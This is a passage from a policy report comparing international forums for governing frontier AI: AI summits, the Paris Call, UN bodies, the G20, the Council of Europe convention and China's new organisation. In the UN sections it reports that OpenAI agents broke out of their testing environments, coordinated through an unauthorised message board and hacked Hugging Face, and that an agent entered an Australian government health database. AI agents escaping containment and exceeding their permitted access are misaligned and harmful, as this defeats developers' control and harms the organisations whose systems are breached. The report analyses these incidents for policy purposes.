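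But breadth of support cannot be the whole explanation. The Seoul ministers' statement and the Paris statement each had the support of 11 of the 18 G7 and BRICS members, but only the Seoul statement included a promise on thresholds. Bletchley had broader support, from 13 members including the United States and China, yet its participants were franker about severe harm than those in Paris.

The hosts' aims probably matter at least as much. Britain called a summit about frontier safety and the resulting text was on that subject, while India wanted a summit about development. The American government also changed in January 2025, between the Seoul and Paris summits. Four summits are too few to separate these causes, but they give no reason to think that a broad group must avoid discussing severe risk if the host keeps the subject narrow.

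India, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates are the only BRICS members that endorsed a text at every summit. Russia, Iran, Egypt and Ethiopia did so only at New Delhi, so they have never endorsed a summit text that mentions catastrophic harm. South Africa endorsed a text only in Paris.

A new text on severe risk could therefore start with the 13 G7 and BRICS states that accepted the Bletchley language, including both leading AI powers. But the Biden administration negotiated that language, and its successor has been dismissive of what Kratsios calls speculative risks, so American support for repeating it is far from certain.

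### The International AI Safety Report

The report that Bengio agreed to lead at Bletchley became the International AI Safety Report. It reviews the evidence on what advanced AI can do, what harm it might cause and how well the available safeguards work. It does not recommend particular policies, which makes it easier for rival governments to support.

At Seoul, ministers from 27 countries, including the whole G7 and four BRICS members, resolved to support future editions of the report, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The first full edition came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. Thirty countries, including China, nominated members of its advisory panel, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN. A nomination shows that a government wanted to take part, but it does not mean that the government accepts every finding.

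A shared account of the evidence is valuable because some disagreements between the G7 and BRICS, such as the one over open models, are partly about facts.

The report's weakness is that nobody has to act on it. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration mentions it, although each came out only a few weeks after a new edition. The UN's scientific panel may also compete with it for experts and for governments' attention.

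### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, President Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, in Paris and by video, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026). He took a different approach, asking governments and companies to sign the same text rather than trying to sign up as many countries as possible. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents the text as a structured framework for cooperation.

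The signatories made promises in three main areas. On evaluation, they will develop a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, with attention to cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive test findings in a standard format and create a public repository for them. They want the existing network of AI institutes to help make results comparable.

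The signatories favour a common way to classify serious incidents and faster warnings between companies and governments. The warnings would cover cyberattacks, failures to control an AI system, and early signs of serious harm. But they only "recognize the value" of improving existing arrangements, and agreed to explore whether a new mechanism would help. They set no deadline for a warning and did not say which governments should receive it.

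Developers promised to install mechanisms that can restrict, pause or stop the models they control. The promise applies during training and to models that a company uses only internally, so it covers systems the public may not know about. It can't cover copies that other people have downloaded. The signatories acknowledged the danger of people stripping safeguards from open models, but also wanted to preserve the benefits of publishing them. Hugging Face, which distributes open models, and Mistral, which develops them, both signed.

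Developers also agreed to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks. Their promise to support independent testing is weaker, because it applies "where appropriate" and only in line with existing practices. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognised that the law should settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

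### Who signed the Paris Call, and who did not

The published lists differ slightly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states on 9 November, and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine a day later.

| Signatories | On both lists | On one list only |
|---|---|---|
| States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom (Dutch list) |
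| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia | Sakana AI (Canadian list) |

The Canadian list also has four civil-society organisations, including LawZero, which Bengio founded. In the French and Dutch versions, the participants agreed on the urgency of results in "verification", transparency, incident reporting and risk management, but the Canadian version omits verification.

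According to the longer list, four of the seven G7 members signed: Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom. Germany, Italy, the United States and the BRICS members did not, nor did Google and Meta. Stanciuc reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did take part in the discussions.

The Paris Call is more significant than its list of states suggests because Anthropic and OpenAI also joined it. Both develop some of the most capable AI models, and they accepted commitments that their own government had not endorsed. However, Google, Meta and all Chinese developers have not joined, so the call does not cover a large part of frontier AI development.

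China's absence would matter even if every American company signed, because neither country's developers want to pause while the other's continue. The Chinese government therefore has little reason to ask its companies to accept a French text while Google and the US government stay out.

A text that starts in Paris also faces diplomatic obstacles. On the day of the meeting, France was accusing Iran of a cyberattack on refrigeration systems at about 700 shops. Iran is unlikely to join a French-led system for reporting cyber incidents, and several other BRICS members might hesitate to join one in which their partner stood accused.

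### The objection that the Paris Call lacks teeth

CeSIA, which had criticised the New Delhi text in February, also thought the Paris Call lacked means of enforcement. The objection is largely right. The Call contains no penalty and gives no one the job of checking whether a company's shutdown mechanism works. Without shared risk limits, a company can install the mechanism and still decide for itself when, if ever, to use it.

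Only weeks before the Paris Call, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had asked for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Paris Call cites that appeal and the Security Council meeting on AI in September, but repeats neither demand. Bringing companies into the text may have made it harder to include mandatory rules for them.

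The weaker version has a reasonable defence. The signatories promised strict compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise, so a regulator can enforce part of the Call wherever the law already gives it the power. French and Dutch regulators will have such powers under EU law. Employees, customers and journalists can also hold a company to its public promises. This defence is weakest in the United States, where the leading corporate signatories are based and the government has not signed.

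If the repository soon contains comparable test results from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, that would be an early sign that the signatories intend to keep their commitments. Governments outside the Call, including those in BRICS, could use the results too. If the repository is empty in late 2027, that would suggest that CeSIA was right. Britain may also take the work to a forum with more BRICS members, since it wants to bring international AI standards to its G20 presidency in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

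### The next summit

Switzerland plans to host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027. It belongs to neither group and was on a list from each of the first four summits, so it is a more neutral host than France or the United States. The timing is also useful, because the United States will chair the G7 that year and China will chair BRICS.

The Swiss government could offer separate texts to separate groups, as was done in Seoul. A broad declaration could keep the New Delhi signatories together and restore the Bletchley sentence on catastrophic harm. A second text, for willing countries, could define a serious AI incident and specify how quickly a developer or government should report one. Countries that rejected the second text could still sign the first, so no single government could weaken both.

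Washington and Beijing would give up little by agreeing to the second text. They already have their own channel for AI incidents but have yet to say publicly what counts as an incident. If they accepted a common definition in Geneva, other governments could at least ask to receive the same warnings.

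## Working through the United Nations

Every G7 and BRICS state belongs to the United Nations, so no host has to decide whom to invite. The General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote, adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024 and has since created a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue. In September 2026 the Security Council discussed the risk of people losing control of AI. None of this has produced a binding rule on frontier models, and the US government now opposes giving the UN any authority over them.

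### The two resolutions of 2024

On 21 March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development*. The United States led the drafting, and more than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. The members encouraged one another to test AI systems for risks before deployment, make their testing methods compatible, and let users and outsiders report faults. They also called for help for developing countries and asked everyone not to use AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law.

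China led the second resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024. The resolution concentrates on training, infrastructure and shared research for poorer countries, and calls for a business environment that does not discriminate between countries. Chinese diplomats can cite that wording against American export controls, which the resolution does not mention.

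Both resolutions passed by consensus, meaning no member asked for a vote. The United States accepted that poorer countries should get help with AI, and China accepted testing before deployment and fairly strong language on human rights. The common ground is therefore wider than the sponsors' rivalry suggests.

The agreement is also shallow. The members did not say which systems need testing or who should pay for the help, and they set no deadlines, so a government could support both resolutions and change nothing. They also limited both texts to civilian uses of AI. Consensus can hide reluctance too, because a government that dislikes a paragraph may let it pass rather than be the only one to object.

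In a British speech to the Security Council in December 2024, *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, Kariuki thanked the United States for its leadership in AI governance and credited it with the first General Assembly resolution on AI. By February 2026 American policy had changed, and the United States voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI.

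### The scientific panel

The panel and the dialogue come from the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that world leaders adopted in September 2024 as part of the Pact for the Future. Russia tried at the last minute to add a paragraph against UN interference in matters of domestic jurisdiction, but 143 countries voted not to consider it. In August 2025 the Assembly agreed by consensus on how the two bodies would work.

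The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. It reviews existing research on AI's risks, opportunities and effects, excluding military uses. It must write a yearly report that is relevant to policy but doesn't recommend particular policies, and it can also publish short briefs on single subjects. Its role is similar to that of the International AI Safety Report, but the panel answers to the whole UN membership.

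Secretary-General António Guterres chose the candidates from more than 2,600 applicants. In September 2025 he urged governments to nominate "eminent, diverse experts" and to give the panel enough resources for timely work, according to a United Nations transcript. The rules allowed no more than two members with the same nationality or employer, excluded UN staff, and required regional and gender balance. Guterres's list included researchers from the United States, China, Russia and India.

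The Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with two abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United States was the only member of the G7 or BRICS to oppose the appointments, and none abstained. The American delegation argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate. The vote is good evidence that the United States was isolated, but weaker evidence that other countries were enthusiastic, since 72 of the 193 members did not vote.

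The panel's most relevant publication for frontier safety is its September 2026 brief on AI agents. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the panel described how a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked the company Hugging Face. The panel produced an official account that any foreign ministry can cite about two months after the accident, which is quick for the UN.

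The panel can only review what others have found, and no company has to give it records. The incident was unusually well documented. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Hugging Face had reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. If the agents had never left OpenAI's own network, the panel would have depended on OpenAI to tell it what had happened.

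### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss AI policy. Guterres presented the Dialogue and the panel as a way to give every country "a seat at the table" and to reduce fragmentation. The Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva in July 2026, and the next is due in New York in 2027.

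The Geneva session did not produce an agreement, and governments had not designed it to. Under the 2025 resolution, each session ends with a non-binding summary in which the two co-chairs record what participants said. Governments will then use the summaries in talks on "common understandings" about priorities, in time for a review of the Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. If the process succeeds, governments will have a list of subjects on which they agree three years after deciding to hold talks on AI.

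A forum without negotiations still has some use. An Ethiopian official can question an American developer there, which would not happen at a G7 meeting, and governments can float a proposal without having to defend every line. But the Geneva meeting did not settle the main question of whether to create an institution for frontier AI. Two months later, twenty governments were still asking UN members to explore it.

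### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose obligations on every member state. It has 15 members, and any of the five permanent ones can veto a resolution. Of the permanent members, the United States, France and the United Kingdom belong to the G7, and China and Russia belong to BRICS.

Britain organised the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States organised the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*. South Korea followed with an open debate on 24 September 2025. Klare's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* described the debate as part of a major UN effort to assess the technology and consider curbs on it. The 2026 meeting was the first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable models.

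France held the Council's presidency that month. Because the Council deals with threats to peace, France had to justify raising AI there. It argued that AI makes it easier to get dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. The accidents of the summer helped its case. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Australia had already been affected, even though it had no say over how OpenAI controls its agents.

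Four outsiders briefed the Council: Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI also wanted rapid reporting and classification of incidents, along with common standards for measuring what models can do and secure channels for warning governments about new vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems for states to verify one another's claims.

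Bengio told the Security Council that the AI race "is not a law of nature" but the result of choices by AI companies, which often say that competition prevents any one of them from slowing down. He called for governments to license frontier AI. His frankness may hurt the panel he co-chairs, which is supposed to avoid recommending policies. A government that already thinks the panel exceeds its mandate can now cite his recommendation as evidence.

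The meeting was a briefing, so the members had no text to vote on. The positions of the permanent members come mainly from Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese news agency report:

| Permanent member | What its representative wanted |
|---|---|
| France | Common rules within the UN, stronger supervision and a global mechanism for governing AI |
| United Kingdom | Safe AI, transparent companies and better preparation for accidents |
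| United States | No pause in development, and no "drift toward global governance" |
| China | Equal weight for development and security, with the UN as the main channel |
| Russia | Human control of AI, through measures that each state decides for itself |

The British position hardened in a year. In the 2025 debate David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, said the only way forward was "resilience", according to the United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)*. In 2026 the foreign secretary said people would get AI's huge benefits only once regulation was in place.

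The United States and Russia agreed with each other more than with most of their partners, because both want decisions about AI to stay with national governments. Russia still accepted international talks, provided they are inclusive, work by consensus and take place between governments. The last condition would exclude the companies that had just briefed the Council.

China said more about risk than its general slogans suggest. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and for firm action against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI. He also attacked exclusive "small circles" that force countries to choose sides, presumably meaning American-led groups such as Pax Silica. China could support a UN system for reporting accidents and still object to such groups. It has said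 much less about letting anyone inspect Chinese developers.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Two days before the Council met, the leaders of Norway and Finland launched a short appeal that went further than any UN text. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc counted 21 countries a day later.

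The signatories asked companies to adopt transparent safety procedures, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has trusted experts. They asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

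The last idea is the most original. If the threshold were the ability to break into a defended network without help, a model that passed a test for it would trigger a meeting of governments. At present, the developer's own government might be the only one to know. The signatories did not propose a threshold or say what governments should do once they met. They also addressed their request for mandatory testing to companies, but only a legislature can compel an unwilling company to test its models.

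G7 members Canada and Germany signed the Call, as did BRICS members South Africa and the United Arab Emirates and BRICS partner country Kazakhstan. South Africa's signature is notable because it was the only BRICS member missing from the much vaguer New Delhi declaration in February. The signatories promised to strengthen oversight without widening the gap in access to AI, which probably made the text easier for these countries to accept than one about security alone.

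None of the five permanent members was among the first signatories. President Trump rejected AI oversight outright the same week. China and Russia had their own reasons to hesitate, since an institution able to verify claims would eventually want to inspect their data centres. France's absence was more surprising, and Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* mentioned it in the headline. Two days later, the French foreign minister asked the Council for something very similar, and President Macron published the Paris Call in November. France may have preferred to lead its own initiative, but the result was two appeals with overlapping aims and different signatories.

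### How states voted on autonomous weapons

The General Assembly adopts most of its texts on civilian AI by consensus, so it is hard to tell from them which states disagree with each other. Disagreements are easier to see in its votes on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action.

In 2023, Austria led the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. In the Assembly's disarmament committee, 164 states, including the whole G7, voted for it, 5 voted against and 8 abstained. Among today's BRICS members, Brazil and South Africa supported the resolution, India and Russia opposed it, and China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates abstained.

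The G7 had also split by the committee's vote in November 2025. That year's resolution passed by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States voted against it, along with Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, but the other G7 members did not. On this subject, Canada and Germany now have more in common with Brazil and South Africa than with the United States.

India and Russia argued that the subject belonged in the existing Geneva talks under the UN convention on conventional weapons. The forum matters because the convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule, whereas a majority in the General Assembly can outvote objectors. BRICS leaders may call for a central UN role in AI, but some of them want it only in forums where they can block the outcome.

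The votes need careful reading because supporting a study commits a government to very little. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* records that Guterres wanted weapons that operate without human control banned by 2026. On 24 November 2026 he was still telling the Security Council that "killer robots must have no place in our future", according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

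### Legitimacy, speed and the veto

The UN's main advantage is that no member state can say it was excluded from writing the rules. Russia, Iran, Egypt and Ethiopia have mostly been absent from the AI summits, but they have the same vote in the General Assembly as Japan. Governments also increasingly want to discuss AI there. In September 2026 it came up in 128 of 194 speeches in the Assembly's general debate, compared with five four years earlier. However, Taiwan, an important chip supplier, is not a UN member, so its government would have no vote on a UN agreement.

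Critics say the UN is too slow, and the timing of its work on AI supports that criticism. Leaders agreed to create the panel and the dialogue in September 2024. The Assembly appointed the panel 17 months later, and the dialogue held its first full session 22 months after the agreement. A campaign by more than 200 public figures, including 10 Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on binding red lines by the end of 2026. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reported that no such agreement existed four months before that deadline.

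Setting up a UN body takes much longer than using it. The panel took two months to publish on the Hugging Face attack. Speed also matters less for some tasks. A definition of a serious incident could stay useful for years, while a limit on training might need revision every few months. The UN could settle the definition and leave the limit to a smaller group.

The veto is a more serious obstacle to binding rules, but only in the Security Council. Any permanent member could block a resolution on frontier AI, and the United States probably would. However, the veto mostly prevents the Council from adopting rules that would not work anyway, because the United States or China, the two leading AI powers, would ignore them.

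The permanent members have also agreed on binding rules when they feared the same people. In 2004 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1540, which requires every state to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. China's call for action against terrorists who misuse AI, and Amodei's proposal on biological weapons, would fit that model. The great powers might accept such a resolution because it would restrain criminals and companies but not their own programmes, though this is also its weakness.

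Council members can take some steps without a resolution, such as issuing joint statements, which are not binding but which no permanent member can veto. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* discusses a joint statement that four members made on 31 December 2025. In it, the four members stressed that any use of AI must follow international law but avoided taking a position on who should govern the technology. This allows members to monitor how AI affects security while they continue to disagree about who should govern it.

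### Technical capacity and American reluctance

The UN has no laboratory that can test a frontier model, and much of its money comes from governments that sometimes withhold it. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants independent verification to replace companies' own reports, but whoever does it would need computing power and access to the models.

National AI institutes could do the testing, and the panel could check their methods and explain the results to governments without an institute of their own. That would be cheaper than a UN laboratory and faster to arrange. The difficulty is getting governments to trust each other's tests. Brazil might accept a British test of an American model, but China would be less likely to accept a British test of a Chinese one. Joint testing by institutes from both groups would help, and the UN could at least arrange it without appearing to favour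 either group.

American reluctance is the hardest objection to answer, because the United States holds most of the world's AI compute. Supporters of the UN can point out that American policy changed between 2024 and 2026 and may change again, and that the American companies with the most to lose asked the Council for common standards. American researchers also serve on the panel their government voted against.

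Those replies are enough for work that doesn't need US consent, such as assessing the science, training testers and agreeing on what counts as an incident, but not for limiting frontier training. The Assembly can outvote the United States, as it did over the panel's members, but its vote doesn't give inspectors access to American laboratories.

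## Working through the G20, a treaty or a new organisation

Governments that find the UN too slow or too weak have three other routes. The G20 is a much smaller forum that includes both the United States and China, and Britain wants it to agree on AI safety in 2027. The Council of Europe has written a binding treaty on AI, but it has not taken effect because too few states have ratified it. China has founded a new organisation in Shanghai, apparently without any G7 state.

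### The G20's AI texts before 2026

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. Its members include the whole G7 and seven of the eleven BRICS states: Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Egypt and Ethiopia take part only through the African Union, while Iran and the United Arab Emirates have no seat. Like the G7 and BRICS, the G20 decides by consensus and cannot make law.

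In June 2019, under Japan's presidency, G20 members adopted the G20 AI Principles. They took the wording from a recommendation the OECD had adopted a month earlier. The five principles cover inclusive growth, human-centred values, transparency, safety and accountability. Under the safety principle, an AI system should work properly and pose no unreasonable risk, even if someone misuses it in a foreseeable way.

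China, India and Russia do not belong to the OECD, yet they accepted the wording of its AI principles within weeks once it reached them through the G20. This is good evidence that the G20 can get BRICS members to accept a text written by rich countries, but weaker evidence that the text has any effect. The principles have no deadlines or reporting requirements, and governments interpret terms such as fairness very differently.

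Later presidencies moved the G20's work on AI towards development. The G20's ministerial declaration (2024), from the digital ministers' meeting in Maceió, Brazil, in September 2024, lists AI for "inclusive sustainable development and inequalities reduction" among the ministers' subjects. South Africa, which held the presidency in 2025, ran a task force on AI, data governance and innovation. The G20's *Chair's Statement* (2025) from the Cape Town meeting records a need for every nation to take a meaningful part in shaping AI. It also records support for the rights of individual jurisdictions. The United States then boycotted the leaders' summit in Johannesburg, where the other leaders adopted a declaration.

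### The American presidency of 2026

The United States took over the G20 presidency for 2026 and is due to host the leaders' summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. It left South Africa off the guest list and added Poland (*US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites*, The Rio Times, 2026). The Russian daily Izvestia reported in August that most members opposed isolating South Africa because they feared it would damage the group's legitimacy and its work with the Global South. Washington has also not invited the UN, the IMF or the World Bank (Fitzgerald and Massoud, *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit*, 2026). The UN secretary-general will therefore not be there to present the work of the UN's scientific panel.

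The main G20 text on AI this year came from ministers who met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 2 September. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "all 20 countries" had agreed to it, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). The G20 has 19 member countries and two regional unions, so his count does not settle whether South Africa took part. Trade was harder to agree on than technology. MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026) reported that China accepted only part of a separate statement by finance ministers.

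In their innovation ministerial statement (2026), G20 ministers called on members to write their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies". They wanted governments to adopt AI in public services, train workers and remove unnecessary barriers to trade. They also affirmed that consumers would decide through free competition which AI models best meet their needs. But competition does little about harm that crosses borders. The word "safety" appears once in the statement, in a passage about using AI to compare data between trading partners.

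The ministers attached *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), in which they favoured existing rules for each sector over new ones and asked regulators to consider what people lose when a useful technology arrives late. These principles are sensible for a medical device, which a health regulator already understands. A government could also use them to justify a law on frontier models. The ministers accepted new regulation for problems that existing law cannot adequately address, and no health or transport regulator is responsible for deciding whether a company may start a very large training run.

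One line in the ministers' statement is directly useful for safety. The ministers encouraged all members to "advance measurement science for AI", which means finding better ways to measure what models do. Having accepted this line, China and Russia could hardly object in principle to a shared testing method.

The Miami summit is unlikely to go much further. The Star's *US hollows out G20 agenda* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said the United States had emptied the agenda and saw the summit as a "backdrop" for a meeting between Trump and Xi. That meeting could still help if the two presidents agreed on what their new incident channel covers.

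### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 in 2027 and will host the leaders in Manchester on 27 and 28 November, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants them to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

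- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham's immediate concern is AI that improves itself without human direction. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the part of a letter from the AI Security Institute that he read to MPs on 30 November. The institute told him that companies were already using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. It said how far this would eventually go was "highly uncertain".

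The first and last guardrails look fairly easy for the G20 to accept. Xi has called for AI to remain under human control, Russia supports the same idea if each state chooses its own measures, and nobody publicly favours giving criminals access to AI. Incident reporting is harder because governments have not agreed on what an incident is. Independent checks are harder still because China has not said that outsiders may examine its developers, and the US government prefers voluntary arrangements with American developers.

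G20 members could therefore agree to the whole Compact but weaken its two most useful parts by making them voluntary or subject to national circumstances. A reporting deadline would make this harder. Britain's cyber security bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If the Compact applied the same deadline to frontier developers, outsiders could at least notice some of the failures.

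Britain has more to offer than most hosts. The Prime Minister's Office says the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit and share its expertise with other countries. The latest budget provided £500 million for testing frontier models, defending against AI-enabled attacks and protecting public services. Brazil or Indonesia could use a British testing method long before either could build an equivalent institute.

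*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham has presented Britain as an "honest broker". Beijing has some reason to doubt this, since Britain was an early partner in the American-led Pax Silica coalition. Inviting South Africa back to the G20 would be an easy way to show some independence from Washington.

The British government also wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting makes sense if British companies would otherwise lose business to less regulated rivals. But the Manchester summit is nearly a year after Burnham's speech, and any G20 member could block the Compact there, leaving Britain with neither an agreement nor a law. Britain could reduce that risk by preparing a bill now and changing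 the details later.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. In September 2024 it opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature. It describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty in the field.

States that join must ensure that AI systems respect seven principles, including privacy, equality, reliability and accountability. They must repeatedly assess risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and take measures to prevent harm. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system. If a welfare office used AI to refuse a claim, for instance, the claimant should get enough information to challenge the decision and be able to complain to an authority. Authorities must also be able to ban or suspend particular uses of AI.

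The convention has large exemptions. It does not apply to national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although these must still respect international law. It also excludes research and development, unless testing a system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a far more capable model than any in use today with little constraint from the convention.

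The Council of Europe's AI convention is looser on private companies than on public authorities. States "shall apply" it to public authorities but need only "address" the risks from companies in a way that fits its purpose, according to SecurityWeek. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that Norway will apply the convention's own principles to companies, the EU will rely on its AI Act, and Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* traces the convention's scope to its negotiation within the Council of Europe.

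By June 2026, the EU and 20 states had signed, including Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. France, Germany and Italy have not signed separately, but the EU's participation covers them in the areas where the EU has authority. Only the EU has ratified, on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* that the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so it cannot supply any of those three, and all of them are still missing. The Biden administration signed for the United States, but its successor rejects global governance of AI and is unlikely to ask the Senate to approve the treaty.

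No BRICS state has signed the convention, mainly because only Council of Europe members, the EU and the outside states that helped to draft it can do so. The outside states listed by the Council of Europe include Australia, Canada, Peru and Uruguay, but none belongs to BRICS. Russia was a member of the Council when preparatory work began in 2019, but the organisation expelled it in 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine. Other states can join only after the convention enters into force, and only if every existing party agrees to invite them. The fact that China and Brazil have not signed is therefore not evidence that either refused.

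Some BRICS states would probably refuse to join anyway. The *Convention-cadre du Conseil de l'Europe sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2024) refers in its preamble to extending cooperation to other states "that share the same values", and China is unlikely to let European governments judge its record on democracy. Brazil and South Africa are better candidates because their data protection laws already rest on individual rights. Uruguay's signature in 2025 shows that the convention can appeal to a country outside the rich world's usual alliances, though Uruguay helped write it.

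Representatives of the parties to the convention will meet to assess how well governments are carrying it out. They can hold public hearings but cannot send inspectors into laboratories.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, China published its 13-point action plan on AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. They want the organisation to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The organisation will be an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai.

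The founders include at least four BRICS members: China, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, also names Belarus, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, and counts 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan signed too. Neither Stan nor Xinhua mentions India, South Africa or any G7 state among the founders. Besides a signed agreement, the organisation needs staff and money to test models or train officials.

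Supporters argue that developing countries need a permanent place to work on AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and said the next day that a handful of countries or companies could not be left to govern the technology, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xi Jinping called the organisation an answer to the Global South. Xinhua reports only praise, but the need is real because BRICS has no permanent staff, the UN has no testing laboratory, and the European convention is not open to most developing countries. A permanent office could train Ethiopian testers over several years.

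Critics fear a split into two rival camps, and the membership so far supports that fear. None of the 11 founders that Stan and Xinhua name has signed the Council of Europe convention, although one of them, Serbia, is a Council of Europe member and could have signed it too.

China's role as both the organisation's host and a supplier of AI models is another difficulty. Suppose a Pakistani ministry asks the organisation whether an American or a Chinese model is safer for its hospitals. Even an honest answer in favour of the Chinese model would look suspicious if Chinese officials ran the testing office. The organisation could address that suspicion by publishing unfavourable test results for Chinese models and letting outsiders repeat the tests.

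The organisation is more clearly needed for training and access than for safety rules. Two bodies can offer similar courses for officials without doing harm, but a second definition of an AI incident would be harmful because a developer could report an accident under the Shanghai organisation's definition and not under any other.

### Matching forums to tasks

The forums differ most in who takes part and in whether anyone can check that promises are kept. In the table, "speed" means the time needed to reach or use an agreement.

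| Forum | Are the US and China both in it? | Legal force | Speed | Technical capacity | Ability to check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7, including the Hiroshima process | US only | None | Months | High, mainly American and British | Public reports that nobody verifies |
| BRICS | China only | None | About a year per declaration | Mostly China's | None |
| US–China channel and dialogue | Yes | None | Possibly hours, but untested | High on both sides | None so far |
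| AI summits | Yes, but they do not always sign | None | About a year per text | From national AI institutes and outside scientists | None |
| Paris Call | Neither has signed | None, unless national law adds it | No deadlines | High among the companies that signed | A planned store of test results |
| UN General Assembly, panel and dialogue | Yes | None | Years to set up, months to report | Expert reviewers, no laboratory | None |
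| UN Security Council | Yes, each with a veto | Can bind every state | Days if no veto, otherwise never | None for AI | Could order inspections, but has none for AI |
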